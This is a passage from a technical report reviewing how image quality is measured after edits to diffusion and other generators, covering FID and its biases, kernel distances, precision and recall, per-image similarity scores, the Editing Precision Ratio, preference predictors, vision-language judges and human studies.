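Researchers use small samples because generating images is slow. Zhang and colleagues' method needs about 16 seconds per image, so for a single setting, 480 images take a little over two hours, 10,000 take nearly two days, and 50,000 would take more than nine days. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) says that the bias can affect comparisons at practical sample sizes, but that generating enough images to remove it takes a lot of computation when the evaluation has to be repeated during development.

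Small samples can still be good enough to tune a method. *ScaleErasure* (2026), which removes concepts from an image generator that isn't a diffusion model, used 500 images to compare settings, then repeated the comparison with 10,000 and found the same trends. In the repeat, FID fell steadily from 4.56 to 2.60 across one parameter's range. Detecting such a large, consistent effect within one model is easier than deciding whether an edited model is half a point worse than the original.

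FID also depends on the software used to compute it. Programs shrink images to the classifier's input size in different ways, and some leave jagged edges. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), Parmar and colleagues found in 2021 that such choices can produce vastly different scores, and they released a standard version, Clean-FID. A FID copied from another paper is therefore a poor baseline for an intervention, even when both papers use 10,000 COCO images.

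### Harmless changes that raise FID

FID can also overstate damage, because it can rise when images have merely become less like the reference photographs. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from generating nudity. On 3,000 COCO prompts, FID rose from 37.35 to 52.28. The CLIP score barely changed, from 0.313 to 0.311, and accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, colours, counts and positions, improved from 42.08 to 47.83 percent.

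Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to training the model on its own images, which drew it away from COCO photographs. They treat FID as a measure of that shift and not of visual quality. This is plausible, but the other two scores support it only weakly. Neither measures artifacts, and the training prompts included more than 7,100 that resemble GenEval's, so an improvement on GenEval was to be expected. UCE, which corrects the weights directly, left FID almost unchanged at 37.41, but its effect was much weaker. On a set of risky prompts, a detector found 182 exposed body parts in UCE's images, compared with 31 for Kumar and colleagues' model and 646 for the original.

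Cleaner evidence comes from a change that nobody would call damage, which is to let the sampler take more steps. Extra steps reduce numerical error, and with Stable Diffusion 1.5 they raise the images' ImageReward, a learned score of human preference. Yet FID against COCO gets worse. (Raising the guidance scale has the same two effects, but guidance also reduces variety, so that increase in FID may reflect a real loss.)

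Lee and Kim explain the effect of the extra steps by splitting FID into directions. In the sharpness example, each reference value moved to a partner in the other set. With 2,048 features, the feature vector $x$ of a reference image moves to a new position $T(x)$. For any direction $w$ of length one, they define

$$\text{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(w^{\top}(x-T(x))\big)^2\big],$$

the average squared move along that direction. Over a complete set of perpendicular directions these amounts add up exactly to FID, so each direction has a definite share.

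They then looked for the directions with the largest shares of the FID and tried to name them. For each of 24 photographic concepts, such as brightness or crowding, they used CLIP to find the COCO images that showed it most and least. The difference between the two groups' average features gives a direction for the concept. At 50 steps the total FID was 14.6. A single direction accounted for 24.0 percent of it, and the next two for 3.8 and 2.5 percent. The largest matched "composition simplicity", meaning that Stable Diffusion's pictures tend to show one clean subject while COCO's photographs are more cluttered.

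Two thirds of the increase in FID from 15 to 50 steps lay along this one direction. The extra steps made the compositions even simpler. Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with other reference sets, each with its own captions. More steps also raised FID against ImageNet and Flickr30K, but lowered it against two collections of faces and barely changed it against a collection of aesthetically pleasing images. The same improvement to the sampler can therefore improve or worsen FID, depending on the reference images.

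The name is approximate, because a mixture of the named concepts reproduces the direction with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Lee and Kim measured the composition-simplicity direction by itself and found that it accounted for 10.9 percent of FID and about two fifths of the increase. They also found a similar leading direction with another network's features, so the direction is less likely to be an artifact of Inception.

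The same split would be useful after an intervention, because total FID can't separate a change in what the pictures show from a loss of fidelity. Their image experiments don't include an intervention. If the red-dress edit raised FID mainly along composition simplicity, perhaps because the garden became plainer, the content would have changed, whereas an increase along directions that match blur or broken texture would mean the images had lost fidelity.

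### Kernel distances and other features

One way to improve on FID is to drop the assumption that features form a Gaussian cloud. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) and CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, both do this. They start from a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that is large when two images have similar features and small when they don't. Jia and colleagues give the formula for the distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

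$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are random reference images and $y$ and $y'$ random generated ones. It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. KID uses Inception features and CMMD uses CLIP's.

FID was zero between the real photographs and the earlier set of eight images (six at 5, one at 3, one at 7). A kernel distance can separate them, even with a crude kernel that equals 1 for two images with the same value and 0 otherwise. Two random photographs match half the time, two random images from the set of eight match 59 percent of the time, and a photograph never matches an image from that set. The squared distance is therefore $0.5+0.59-0=1.09$.

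Kernel distances also have estimators without the sample-size bias. When *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reduced samples of medical images from 600 to 50, FID rose by a median of 29 percent, while KID on the same images stayed the same. However, kernel distances are noisier. *M3-Score* (2026) drew repeated samples of 100 radiology images and found that FID varied by 3.6 percent between samples and a kernel distance by 6.7 percent, though the kernel distance's average hardly changed across a twentyfold range of sample sizes. For a few hundred edited images, KID is therefore right on average but needs repeated samples, while FID varies less but may be biased.

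KID and CMMD are also insensitive to rare damage. If a share $p$ of the images is damaged and the rest are untouched, the squared kernel distance is $p^2$ times its value when all the images are damaged. With $p=0.05$, that is 0.25% of the value, even less than the Fréchet formula gave in the earlier example.

The other option is to keep the formula and change the network that supplies the features. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, is the usual choice. In 2023 Stein and colleagues asked people to tell real images from generated ones and found that distances computed from DINOv2 features agreed best with how often people were fooled. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between distance and human error rate on that benchmark for four datasets. A good distance should fall as people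 make more mistakes, so the ideal correlation is −1.

| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet, Inception features (FID) | −0.96 | 0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| Kernel, Inception features (KID) | −0.95 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| Fréchet, DINOv2 features | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| Kernel, DINOv2 features | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.92 | −0.47 |
| CMMD | −0.96 | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.20 |

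The choice between the Fréchet and kernel formulas makes little difference. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 changes the results a lot on ImageNet and bedrooms, where FID was useless or had the wrong sign, but Inception did slightly better on faces. Newer networks aren't always better. With features from SimCLRv2, which also learns largely without labels, the Fréchet distance had a correlation of 0.52 on ImageNet, which is again the wrong sign. Each column covers only 7 to 13 generators, most of them several years old and none of them edited models, so the table supports using DINOv2 alongside FID more than it supports any exact ranking.

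### Precision and recall

All of these distances combine loss of fidelity with failure to cover the variety in the reference set. Precision and recall measure the two separately. In the usual construction, given by Bhat and colleagues, each real image is the centre of a ball in feature space just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the region these balls cover, which represents where real images lie. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region built the same way around the generated images.

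If an edit leaves every garden picture sharp but always puts the woman in the same pose, precision stays high and recall drops. If it blurs the pictures but keeps their variety, precision drops, and recall may hold up better. FID can rise in both cases, and which failure it mostly reflects depends on the reference images, according to *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026). Across six datasets, FID behaved more like precision when the reference images were similar, as with portraits, and more like recall when they were diverse. COCO is presumably diverse, so FID measured against it may reflect coverage more than artifacts.

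Precision also detects rare damage better, because it counts the generated images that fall inside the real region. If 5 percent of the images leave that region, precision falls by 5 percent of its former value. In Yang and colleagues' tests, real ImageNet photographs that were not in the reference set had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66. Damage to 5 percent of the images would lower that precision to about 0.71, a small drop but one that can be measured with a few thousand images.

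Many generators have higher precision than those real photographs and lower recall. VAR, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, scored 0.82 on precision and 0.59 on recall. Higher precision can therefore mean that a model produces fewer unusual images. In Ristori and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, precision on DINOv2 features tended to be lower for generators that fooled people more often (a correlation of −0.71). A single odd photograph in the reference set can also have a very large ball around it, and a damaged image may fall inside and be counted as realistic. Two variants, density and coverage, are less sensitive to such outliers. Precision is more useful for comparing an edited model with its unedited counterpart, alongside recall, than as a score of realism.

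### Optimizing FID directly

Yang and colleagues compared 50,000 real validation photographs from ImageNet with the training photographs and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower. By this measure, their images are closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs are, although people can still easily tell the generated images from real ones.

To find out how well a very low FID reflects image quality, researchers trained generators to minimise it. A training step normally handles about a thousand images, far too few for a usable estimate, and training on these estimates worsened a small generator's FID from 3.31 to 3.84. Their FD-loss computes the distance over a large population of recent images, or over running averages of their features, but backpropagates only through the current batch. It lowered the same generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81,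 and a larger generator reached 0.72.

They then repeated the training with features from other networks, and judged all the results by a broader score, FDr⁶. For each of six networks, this score divides the generated images' Fréchet distance from the training set by the validation photographs' distance from it:

$$\text{FDr}^6=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\text{FD}_i(\text{generated},\,\text{training})}{\text{FD}_i(\text{validation},\,\text{training})}.$$

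Raw distances from different networks can differ by orders of magnitude, so the metric divides each one by the same network's distance for real validation photographs, which therefore score exactly 1. The six networks are Inception, ConvNeXt V2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP, which learned from class labels, from images alone, or from images with captions.

| Features used in training | FID | FDr⁶ |
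|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception features gave the best FID and only a modest improvement in FDr⁶. The models trained on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 have worse FIDs than the starting model, yet in Yang and colleagues' sample images they produce better-formed objects than the model with the lowest FID. In another experiment, which turned a 50-step generator into a one-step generator, FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76 while FDr⁶ worsened from 15.65 to 22.48.

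The claim about better-formed objects is based on looking at samples. The accompanying human study didn't test that claim, but found that people preferred images from models trained on the three-network combination to images from the models they started from, and preferred real photographs to images from any of the generators. FDr⁶ is also biased toward the trained models, because three of its six networks were used to train them. CLIP was not used in training, and its ratio still fell from 23.30 to 9.81, so the improvement isn't confined to the networks that were.

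A second group, Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), has since used the score in *FeaTok* to evaluate a range of ImageNet generators. With guidance, one of these generators, BAR-L, had a ratio of 0.61 on Inception features, better than real photographs, and 7.49 on SigLIP2 features. Its average over all six sets of features was 4.11.

An intervention that leaves FID unchanged may still have changed the images in ways that other features would reveal. FDr⁶ is harder to game than FID, but each of its six parts still needs a large sample and uses only means and covariances, so rare damage contributes little to any of them.

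Dividing by a known baseline is easier to reuse than the score itself. Bhat and colleagues split one set of real pathology images into two halves and measured the distance between them, which gives the value that chance alone produces. Across six networks, this floor ranged from 5.9 to 175.2, even with 25,000 images in each half, so a raw distance of 20 could be a clear difference on one network and far below the floor on another. In the garden experiment, the control with two batches of unedited images can supply the floor. The ratio is then the distance between edited and unedited images divided by the distance between the two unedited batches. A ratio near 1 would mean that, on those features, the edit changed the set no more than a new draw of seeds does. A higher ratio would show a change, but for a deliberate edit that includes the intended change, here the red dress.

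## Judging single images: similarity measures, learned scores and human raters

Single-image measures score each picture separately, so they can identify an edited image with a smeared face, which a distance between sets of images can't do, and they also work with a few hundred images. Some compare the edited image with its unedited counterpart to measure preservation. The rest score the edited image alone or against a text, and are meant to measure fidelity, prompt alignment or target effect.

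### Comparing an image with its unedited counterpart

SSIM, the structural similarity index, dates from 2004. It moves a small window across both images and at each position compares the average brightness $\mu$, the spread $\sigma$, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{c_1+2\mu_x\mu_y}{c_1+\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\;\cdot\;\frac{c_2+2\sigma_{xy}}{c_2+\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}.$$

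The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

SSIM is very sensitive to displacement because its covariance term compares pixels in the same position. If a strip of fabric whose pixels alternate between dark and light (0, 1, 0, 1) moves by one pixel (1, 0, 1, 0), the mean stays at 0.5 and the variance at 0.25, but the covariance between the two versions is −0.25. Ignoring the constants, SSIM is then −1, its lowest possible value, for a change nobody would notice. Real textures are less regular, so their scores fall less, but Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026), in *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, cite earlier findings that slight shifts, rotations and rescalings make SSIM fall sharply. SSIM can also miss visible changes. Many programs convert the images to greyscale first, so a red tint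 on the lawn does not lower the score if the brightness stays the same.

LPIPS compares the feature vectors that an image classifier computes at several layers. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, use the common version based on AlexNet, an early classifier. In its standard form the distance is

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{P_l}\sum_{p}\big\|\,w_l\odot(a^{l}_{x,p}-a^{l}_{y,p})\big\|^2,$$

where $a^{l}_{x,p}$ is the feature vector of image $x$ at layer $l$ and position $p$, scaled to length one, and $P_l$ is the number of positions. The weights $w_l$ come from training on people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original.

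LPIPS averages distances over all positions, so a severe flaw in a small area may barely change the score. Suppose an edit smears the woman's face, which fills 2 percent of the picture, and leaves the rest untouched. If the local distance on the face is 0.8, LPIPS is about 0.016, and a faint change of texture across the whole picture could give the same value. LPIPS and SSIM also give the same score when the two images are swapped, so neither can show whether the edit damaged the picture or repaired it.

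DINO similarity converts each image to a single vector and takes the cosine between the two vectors. DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes several networks like DINO on people's judgements of which of two generated variations looks more like a reference image. Both measures tolerate the one-pixel shift that sharply lowers SSIM, and they respond to changes in pose, layout and content. But because a single vector summarises the whole image, a malformed hand may hardly change the score, and two different women in the same dress and pose may score as similar.

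Face-identity similarity fills part of that gap. He and colleagues use ArcFace, a face-recognition network. Their software finds and aligns the face in each image, converts each face into a list of 512 numbers, and computes the cosine between the two lists. The score doesn't measure changes to the garden, the dress or the hands. He and colleagues also follow the common practice of excluding pairs in which the software finds no face. If an edit distorts a face so badly that the software can't find it, the pair is left out of the average instead of lowering it. A paper that uses this score should therefore also report the number of excluded pairs.

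### Measuring outside the edited region

All of these measures count the red dress itself as a difference. To leave it out, researchers draw a mask $M$, equal to 1 on the dress and 0 elsewhere, and average the local distances $d_p$ only where the mask is 0:

$$d_{\text{out}}=\frac{\sum_p (1-M_p)\,d_p}{\sum_p (1-M_p)}.$$

Xu and colleagues' LPIPS distances outside the edited region are of this kind, and GIE-Bench, an editing benchmark, does the same with SSIM.

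The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the mask. In an invented example, the dress fills 20 percent of the picture and has a local distance of 0.5. Some red has leaked onto the bushes around it, affecting 5 percent of the picture, with a distance of 0.4. The rest of the picture has barely changed, with a distance of 0.02.

| Mask | Distance outside the mask |
|---|---|
| Covers exactly the dress | 0.044 |
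| Misses a tenth of the dress | 0.055 |
| Misses a tenth of the dress, and a stronger edit doubles the dress's own distance | 0.067 |
| Covers the dress and the bushes around it | 0.020 |

If the mask is too small, part of the intended change counts as damage. This error grows with the strength of the edit, so a more effective method scores worse even when it causes no extra change outside the dress. A mask that is too large hides the leak, the most likely side effect.

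The edit can also change the shape of the dress. A mask drawn on the unedited image then misses the new parts, so combining masks from both images is safer. Even with a perfect mask, the dress still affects the LPIPS score, because features just outside the mask's edge depend on pixels inside it. Widening the mask by a few pixels reduces this effect but hides a thin strip of background. Reporting scores for a slightly narrower and a slightly wider mask shows whether the ranking of methods depends on the mask's width. DINO similarity and DreamSim have no local distances to average, so researchers must cover the region with the same grey patch in both images before comparing them.

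Some changes outside the mask are correct. If an edit removes a woman, her shadow on the grass should go too, but a masked score counts the shadow's removal as a loss.

### The Editing Precision Ratio

For faces, researchers can measure side effects by name instead of by region, because classifiers exist for dozens of facial attributes. He and colleagues trained an SAE on the bottleneck activations of a diffusion model that generates faces. For each concept, such as "smiling", they then trained a linear map from the SAE's features to a shift in the activations, using CLIP to reward shifts that move the image toward a description such as "smiling face". The features with the largest weights in this map are the ones they match to the concept. To test a feature, they edit photographs by adding a shift along its direction. They score the result with the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR), which divides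 the average change in the target attribute by the average change in all the others:

$$\text{EPR}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{other}}+\epsilon},\qquad \Delta_{\text{target}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f_{\text{target}}(x_i')-f_{\text{target}}(x_i)\big|.$$

Here $x_i$ is an original photograph, $x_i'$ is its edited version and $f$ is a classifier's raw score for an attribute. $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the same average over all the other attributes, and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$.

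For smiling, CASL had a ratio of 4.47, compared with 3.36 for SwiftEdit, a fast text-guided editor, and 3.20 for Asyrp, the h-space method of Kwon and colleagues. Each figure comes from 32 photographs, and the published spreads are wide (±2.32 for CASL and ±2.18 for Asyrp). If those are standard deviations across photographs, the gap between CASL and Asyrp is a little over two standard errors. CASL also had the highest ratio for the other four attributes, but by small margins. For "big nose" it scored 1.06 and the runner-up 1.04.

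The ranking for smiling also depends on the classifier, as the paper's supplement shows.

| Classifier | CASL | Asyrp | SwiftEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (main results) | 4.47 | 3.20 | 3.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.24 | 3.49 | 4.52 |
| VGG16 | 3.63 | 3.74 | 4.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.43 |

CASL has the best EPR only when ResNet18 is the classifier. All four classifiers average about 89 to 92 percent accuracy, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer ResNet18. He and colleagues conclude that EPR is useful mainly for comparing methods under one fixed classifier. But the ranking of the methods changes with the classifier, so fixing one only hides the problem.

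The results also include a column labelled "Recon.", short for reconstruction. The experiment starts from real photographs, so the software first runs the denoising process backwards to find noise that reproduces each one (inversion), then regenerates the picture. The column measures the drift from this round trip with no concept direction applied, not the loss of image quality from passing activations through the SAE. The drift is large, with an LPIPS of 0.169 without an edit, compared with 0.243 after CASL's smiling edit. The column isn't a baseline for every method, because two of the competitors run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and not on the face model.

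Because EPR uses absolute values, an edit that made everyone frown could score as well as one that made everyone smile. An edit that does almost nothing can also outscore a strong one. An edit that moves the smile score by 3 and the others by 0.67 has an EPR of about 4.5, while one that moves them by 0.01 and 0.001 has an EPR of 10. If the second edit had no side effects at all, its EPR would be a million. EPR also indicates little about an edit's strength. In tests by He and colleagues, pushing a single feature harder increased the target change and the side effects together, so EPR stayed nearly constant.

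Averaging over the other attributes hides a large change in any one of them. If a smile edit moves the smile score by 3, the "male" score also by 3, and each of the remaining 38 attribute scores by 0.1, the average side effect is only 0.17. The edit gets an EPR of 17 even though it changes people's apparent sex. A convincing smile also lowers the ratio, because changes in "mouth slightly open" and "high cheekbones" count as side effects.

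The formula also has no term for realism, so blotches on the skin affect the ratio only if they happen to change an attribute score. Realism still influenced the experiment, because He and colleagues chose the strength for each concept by eye, balancing visible change against realism.

Their other measurements support CASL better than EPR does. On smiling, CASL and Asyrp have the same CLIP score for the target text (0.192), so their edits are about equally strong. CASL preserves the original image better, with an LPIPS distance of 0.243 against Asyrp's 0.358 and an identity similarity of 0.57 against 0.24. SwiftEdit has a weaker effect (0.171) and preserves the image no better.

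### CLIP score and preference predictors

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a text. It needs no reference image, but it is a poor guide to fidelity. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) drops it from an evaluation because it can miss failures of realism, visual quality and fine composition. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) found that judging image quality by image-text matching, with either CLIP or a similar network, BLIP, worked about as well as choosing at random.

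Jia and colleagues measured how often the CLIP score is higher for the image in a pair that people prefer. This was true for 65.1 percent of pairs in HPDv2, a large preference dataset, but for only 48.6 percent in its successor, HPDv3, which adds ten newer models; chance would give 50 percent. Their own single-image score, CMMS, reached 74.9 and 61.3 percent on the two datasets. They trained it without human ratings, by corrupting photographs by known amounts and teaching a small network to predict the amount. Some of the corruptions imitate local glitches and misplaced body parts, which makes the method attractive for evaluating interventions, though Jia and colleagues didn't test it on edited activations.

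Preference predictors learn from people's choices directly. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each image a score $s$ and sets the probability that people prefer image A to image B at

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

A difference of 0.4 thus means that about 60 percent of people would choose A. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes the three most common predictors. PickScore is a CLIP model fine-tuned on about 500,000 choices from a public website. ImageReward, built on BLIP, was trained on about 137,000 expert rankings and puts more weight on how well the image matches the prompt. HPSv3 uses a larger vision-language model and about a million comparisons, made under guidelines that cover both looks and faithfulness to the prompt.

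*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026) introduced a larger successor, a predictor trained on about five million votes from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare the outputs of more than 100 models. The predictor doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows its prompt. During training, the developers randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation and added pixel noise, so that such details would affect the score less. The predictor will therefore probably also overlook noise and colour shifts caused by an intervention.

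A preference predictor's score combines several of the quantities in this report, because people's preferences do. If the score against the original prompt falls after the red-dress edit, the cause could be either the new colour or blotchy fabric.

Visible damage may not lower a learned preference score at all. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assembled pairs of images made from the same prompt, one clean and one with artifacts. None of the scoring models tested consistently scored the clean image higher, and many gave the flawed one an equal or higher score. Jia and colleagues also warn that preference models generalise poorly to unfamiliar kinds of images. The people whose votes trained these models were comparing ordinary model outputs, in which blotches from an out-of-distribution activation would have been rare.

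### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer a specific question about an image, such as whether it contains visible corruption, which makes it easier to judge fidelity separately from other qualities. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) compared one such judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with people on the outputs of 14 image models. Three people rated each image on four criteria. The researchers compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two, then repeated the comparison with the model's ratings in place of that person's.

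For prompt relevance, the model's rank correlation with the remaining raters was 0.70, slightly above a human rater's 0.67. It also did better than a human rater on aesthetic quality and coherence. It did worse on artifacts, with 0.59 against 0.64. Its artifact ratings were also too favorable by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale.

These correlations pool good and bad image models, which tends to raise them. For GPT-Image-1's text-to-image results, nearly all of which were rated highly, the correlation between the judge's overall scores and people's was only 0.39. For Infinity's results, which varied more in quality, the correlation was 0.81. An interpretability experiment usually compares images from one model before and after a modest edit, so it is closer to the GPT-Image-1 case.

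*SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice conspicuous local flaws, such as an extra finger. It uses 475 generated images, each with such a flaw, and 356 similar real photographs. Four questions per image cover whether there is an artifact, what part of the picture it affects, which box encloses it and what is wrong. The table gives results for five of the 20 models and for the human raters. The last column, calculated from the first two, shows the artifact rate that each judge would report if an intervention raised the true rate from 10 to 20 percent.

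| Judge | Flawed images it flags | Real photographs it passes | Flawed images with all four answers right | Reported artifact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% | 55% → 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3% | 68.3% | 33.3% | 37% → 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% | 14% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% | 5% → 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% | 0.5% → 0.9% |
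| People | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 10% → 20% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro flags nearly every flawed image, but also half of the real photographs. GPT-5.4 raises no false alarms because it hardly ever reports a flaw. If an intervention doubled the damage, the increase would look small with either judge. With Gemini it would be small relative to the high rate of false alarms, and with GPT-5.4 it would be small in absolute terms. Flash Lite is the best of the five for this purpose, although it usually doesn't identify correctly where the flaw is and what is wrong.

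If a judge flags a share $r$ of damaged images and passes a share $c$ of clean ones, a true artifact rate $p$ produces a reported rate of

$$q=r\,p+(1-c)(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-(1-c)}{r+c-1}.$$

Researchers should estimate $r$ and $c$ from a few hundred of their own images, labeled by people, and use these estimates to correct the judge's rate, rather than borrow the values in the table. Interventions tend to produce blotches, not extra fingers, and false alarms may be more common on generated images than on photographs. When the last three questions asked about a flaw that wasn't there, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered "none of these" to all three on 96 percent of the real photographs, but on fewer than 1 percent of 119 generated images. Such false alarms may explain the gap between Cassano and colleagues' model judge and their annotators on unmodified images. The judges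 tested were models current in early 2026, and newer ones need their own check.

Scores from different judges aren't interchangeable. Troeshestova and colleagues had two models rate ordinary edits by the same image model on the same benchmark. For perceptual quality, GPT-4.1 gave the edits 7.46 out of 10 and Qwen3.5 gave them 7.65. The 0.19 gap is as large as many reported effects, so the same judge, with the same instructions, should score both the edited and unedited images.

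### When SSIM and a model judge disagree

In October 2026, Troeshestova and colleagues extended the *DuET* work, in which an editing model receives only a caption, not the source image, for some of its 50 denoising steps. Doing this in steps 10 to 15 improved every measure of edit quality on all three models they tested. To measure how much this reduced preservation of the source image, they computed SSIM outside the edit mask and asked GPT-4.1 to rate only the unrequested changes, from 0 to 10.

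| Model | SSIM outside the mask | GPT-4.1 preservation score | Mean change in that score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX2-Klein 4B | 0.805 → 0.781 | 7.65 → 7.57 | −0.08 (−0.25 to +0.10) |
| FLUX2-Klein 9B | 0.939 → 0.899 | 8.70 → 8.54 | −0.16 (−0.34 to +0.02) |
| BAGEL | 0.960 → 0.952 | 7.90 → 7.86 | −0.04 (−0.23 to +0.14) |

SSIM fell significantly on every model, but the judge's score did not change significantly on any of them. Troeshestova and colleagues think the judge's score better reflects what a viewer would notice. Redrawing a scene from a caption probably shifts objects by a few pixels, which SSIM penalises heavily.

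Their explanation is plausible, and the judge wasn't simply insensitive, since its score on the 4B model fell by a significant 0.34 when the caption-only steps ran from 25 to 34 instead. But the intervals in the table are still consistent with a real loss, of up to a third of a point on the 9B model. CLIP similarity to the source image also fell, and a shift of a few pixels should hardly affect it. That drop doesn't prove a loss of quality, because the similarity covers the whole image and also falls when the model carries out more of the requested edit. The judge's scores would also follow the same pattern if the method caused small flaws that the judge missed. Troeshestova and colleagues say they haven't tested how either measure tracks human judgment.

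In *DuET*, Troeshestova and colleagues proposed 0.786 as the SSIM value above which losses don't matter for the 4B model, because GPT-4.1's ratings began to fall below that point. In the October version, the ratings don't begin to fall until about 0.76. Both numbers describe one judge and one image model. An SSIM of 0.786 would mean something quite different on BAGEL, whose ordinary edits score 0.960.

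### Setting up a human study

Human raters can settle such disagreements if researchers ask them the right questions. Raters need to see the edited image beside its counterpart to judge preservation, but they should see one image at a time to judge fidelity, because in a side-by-side view they may treat any difference as damage. They should answer separate questions about corruption, the identity of the woman and the colour of the dress, because "Which do you prefer?" combines all three. The order should be random, and raters shouldn't know which method made an image. Including unedited images shows how often raters report damage that no intervention caused, and including a few obviously ruined ones shows who isn't paying attention.

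At least three experts rated each image in Jia and colleagues' benchmark, after practice rounds to align their standards. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues also asked raters to mark the faulty regions, which lets others check what a low score refers to. He and colleagues' study for CASL was more limited. Ten people, who didn't know which method had made each image, rated the target change and the preservation of identity, but not realism. The identity scale was reversed, with 1 for perfect preservation and 10 for a different person, which makes mistakes more likely. He and colleagues report that the ratings largely follow EPR but give no correlation.

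A study should also report how far the raters agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}},$$

where $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the actual disagreement between ratings of the same image and $D_{\text{expected}}$ the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. In *ImagenWorld*'s text-to-image results, alpha ranged from 0.52 for GPT-Image-1 to 0.78 for Infinity. A low value doesn't always mean careless raters, because alpha also drops when the images hardly differ in quality.

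Detecting a small effect takes many images. If raters choose the unedited image 55 percent of the time, the standard error with $n$ independent pairs is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes 400 pairs to put that result two standard errors from an even split, and more to detect it reliably. Asking ten people about the same 40 pairs also yields 400 answers, but they provide less information because answers about the same pair tend to agree. Results for several edits of one picture also tend to be similar, so Troeshestova and colleagues group edits by source image when they calculate the uncertainty of the judge's scores.

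## The cost of passing generation through an interpretable layer

Inserting an interpretable layer can lower image quality even without an edit. If the layer replaces activations with its own reconstructions, whatever it fails to reconstruct is missing from every image, edited or not. The average drop in image quality is the insertion term of the cost, $\mathbb{E}[Q(x_0)-Q(x_L)]$. For SAEs, researchers usually report how well the layer reproduces activations and don't score the resulting images. Image scores exist for concept bottlenecks, but the clearest ones come from a generator that isn't a diffusion model.

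### Explained variance

Explained variance compares an SAE's reconstruction error with the natural spread of the activations:

$$\text{EV} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 0. Shabalin and colleagues report the remainder, the fraction of variance unexplained, and put its typical range at 0.1 to 0.5.

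In the earlier toy example, the dress had the activation $(2,0,0.5)$ and the SAE lost the third number, the sheen. Suppose a red rose in the garden has the activation $(0,2,-0.5)$, because its petals are matt, and that these are the only two activations. Their average is $(1,1,0)$. Each activation is a squared distance of 2.25 from the average, and each reconstruction has a squared error of 0.25, so the explained variance is $1-0.25/2.25=0.89$, even though the SAE has lost all the information about sheen.

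Explained variance is often lower in practice. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for three blocks, three moments of generation and the two guidance passes, and explained variance ranged from 36.4 to 77.7 percent. These SAEs reconstruct only the update that a block adds to the residual stream, so losing half of the variance doesn't mean later layers lose half of their input.

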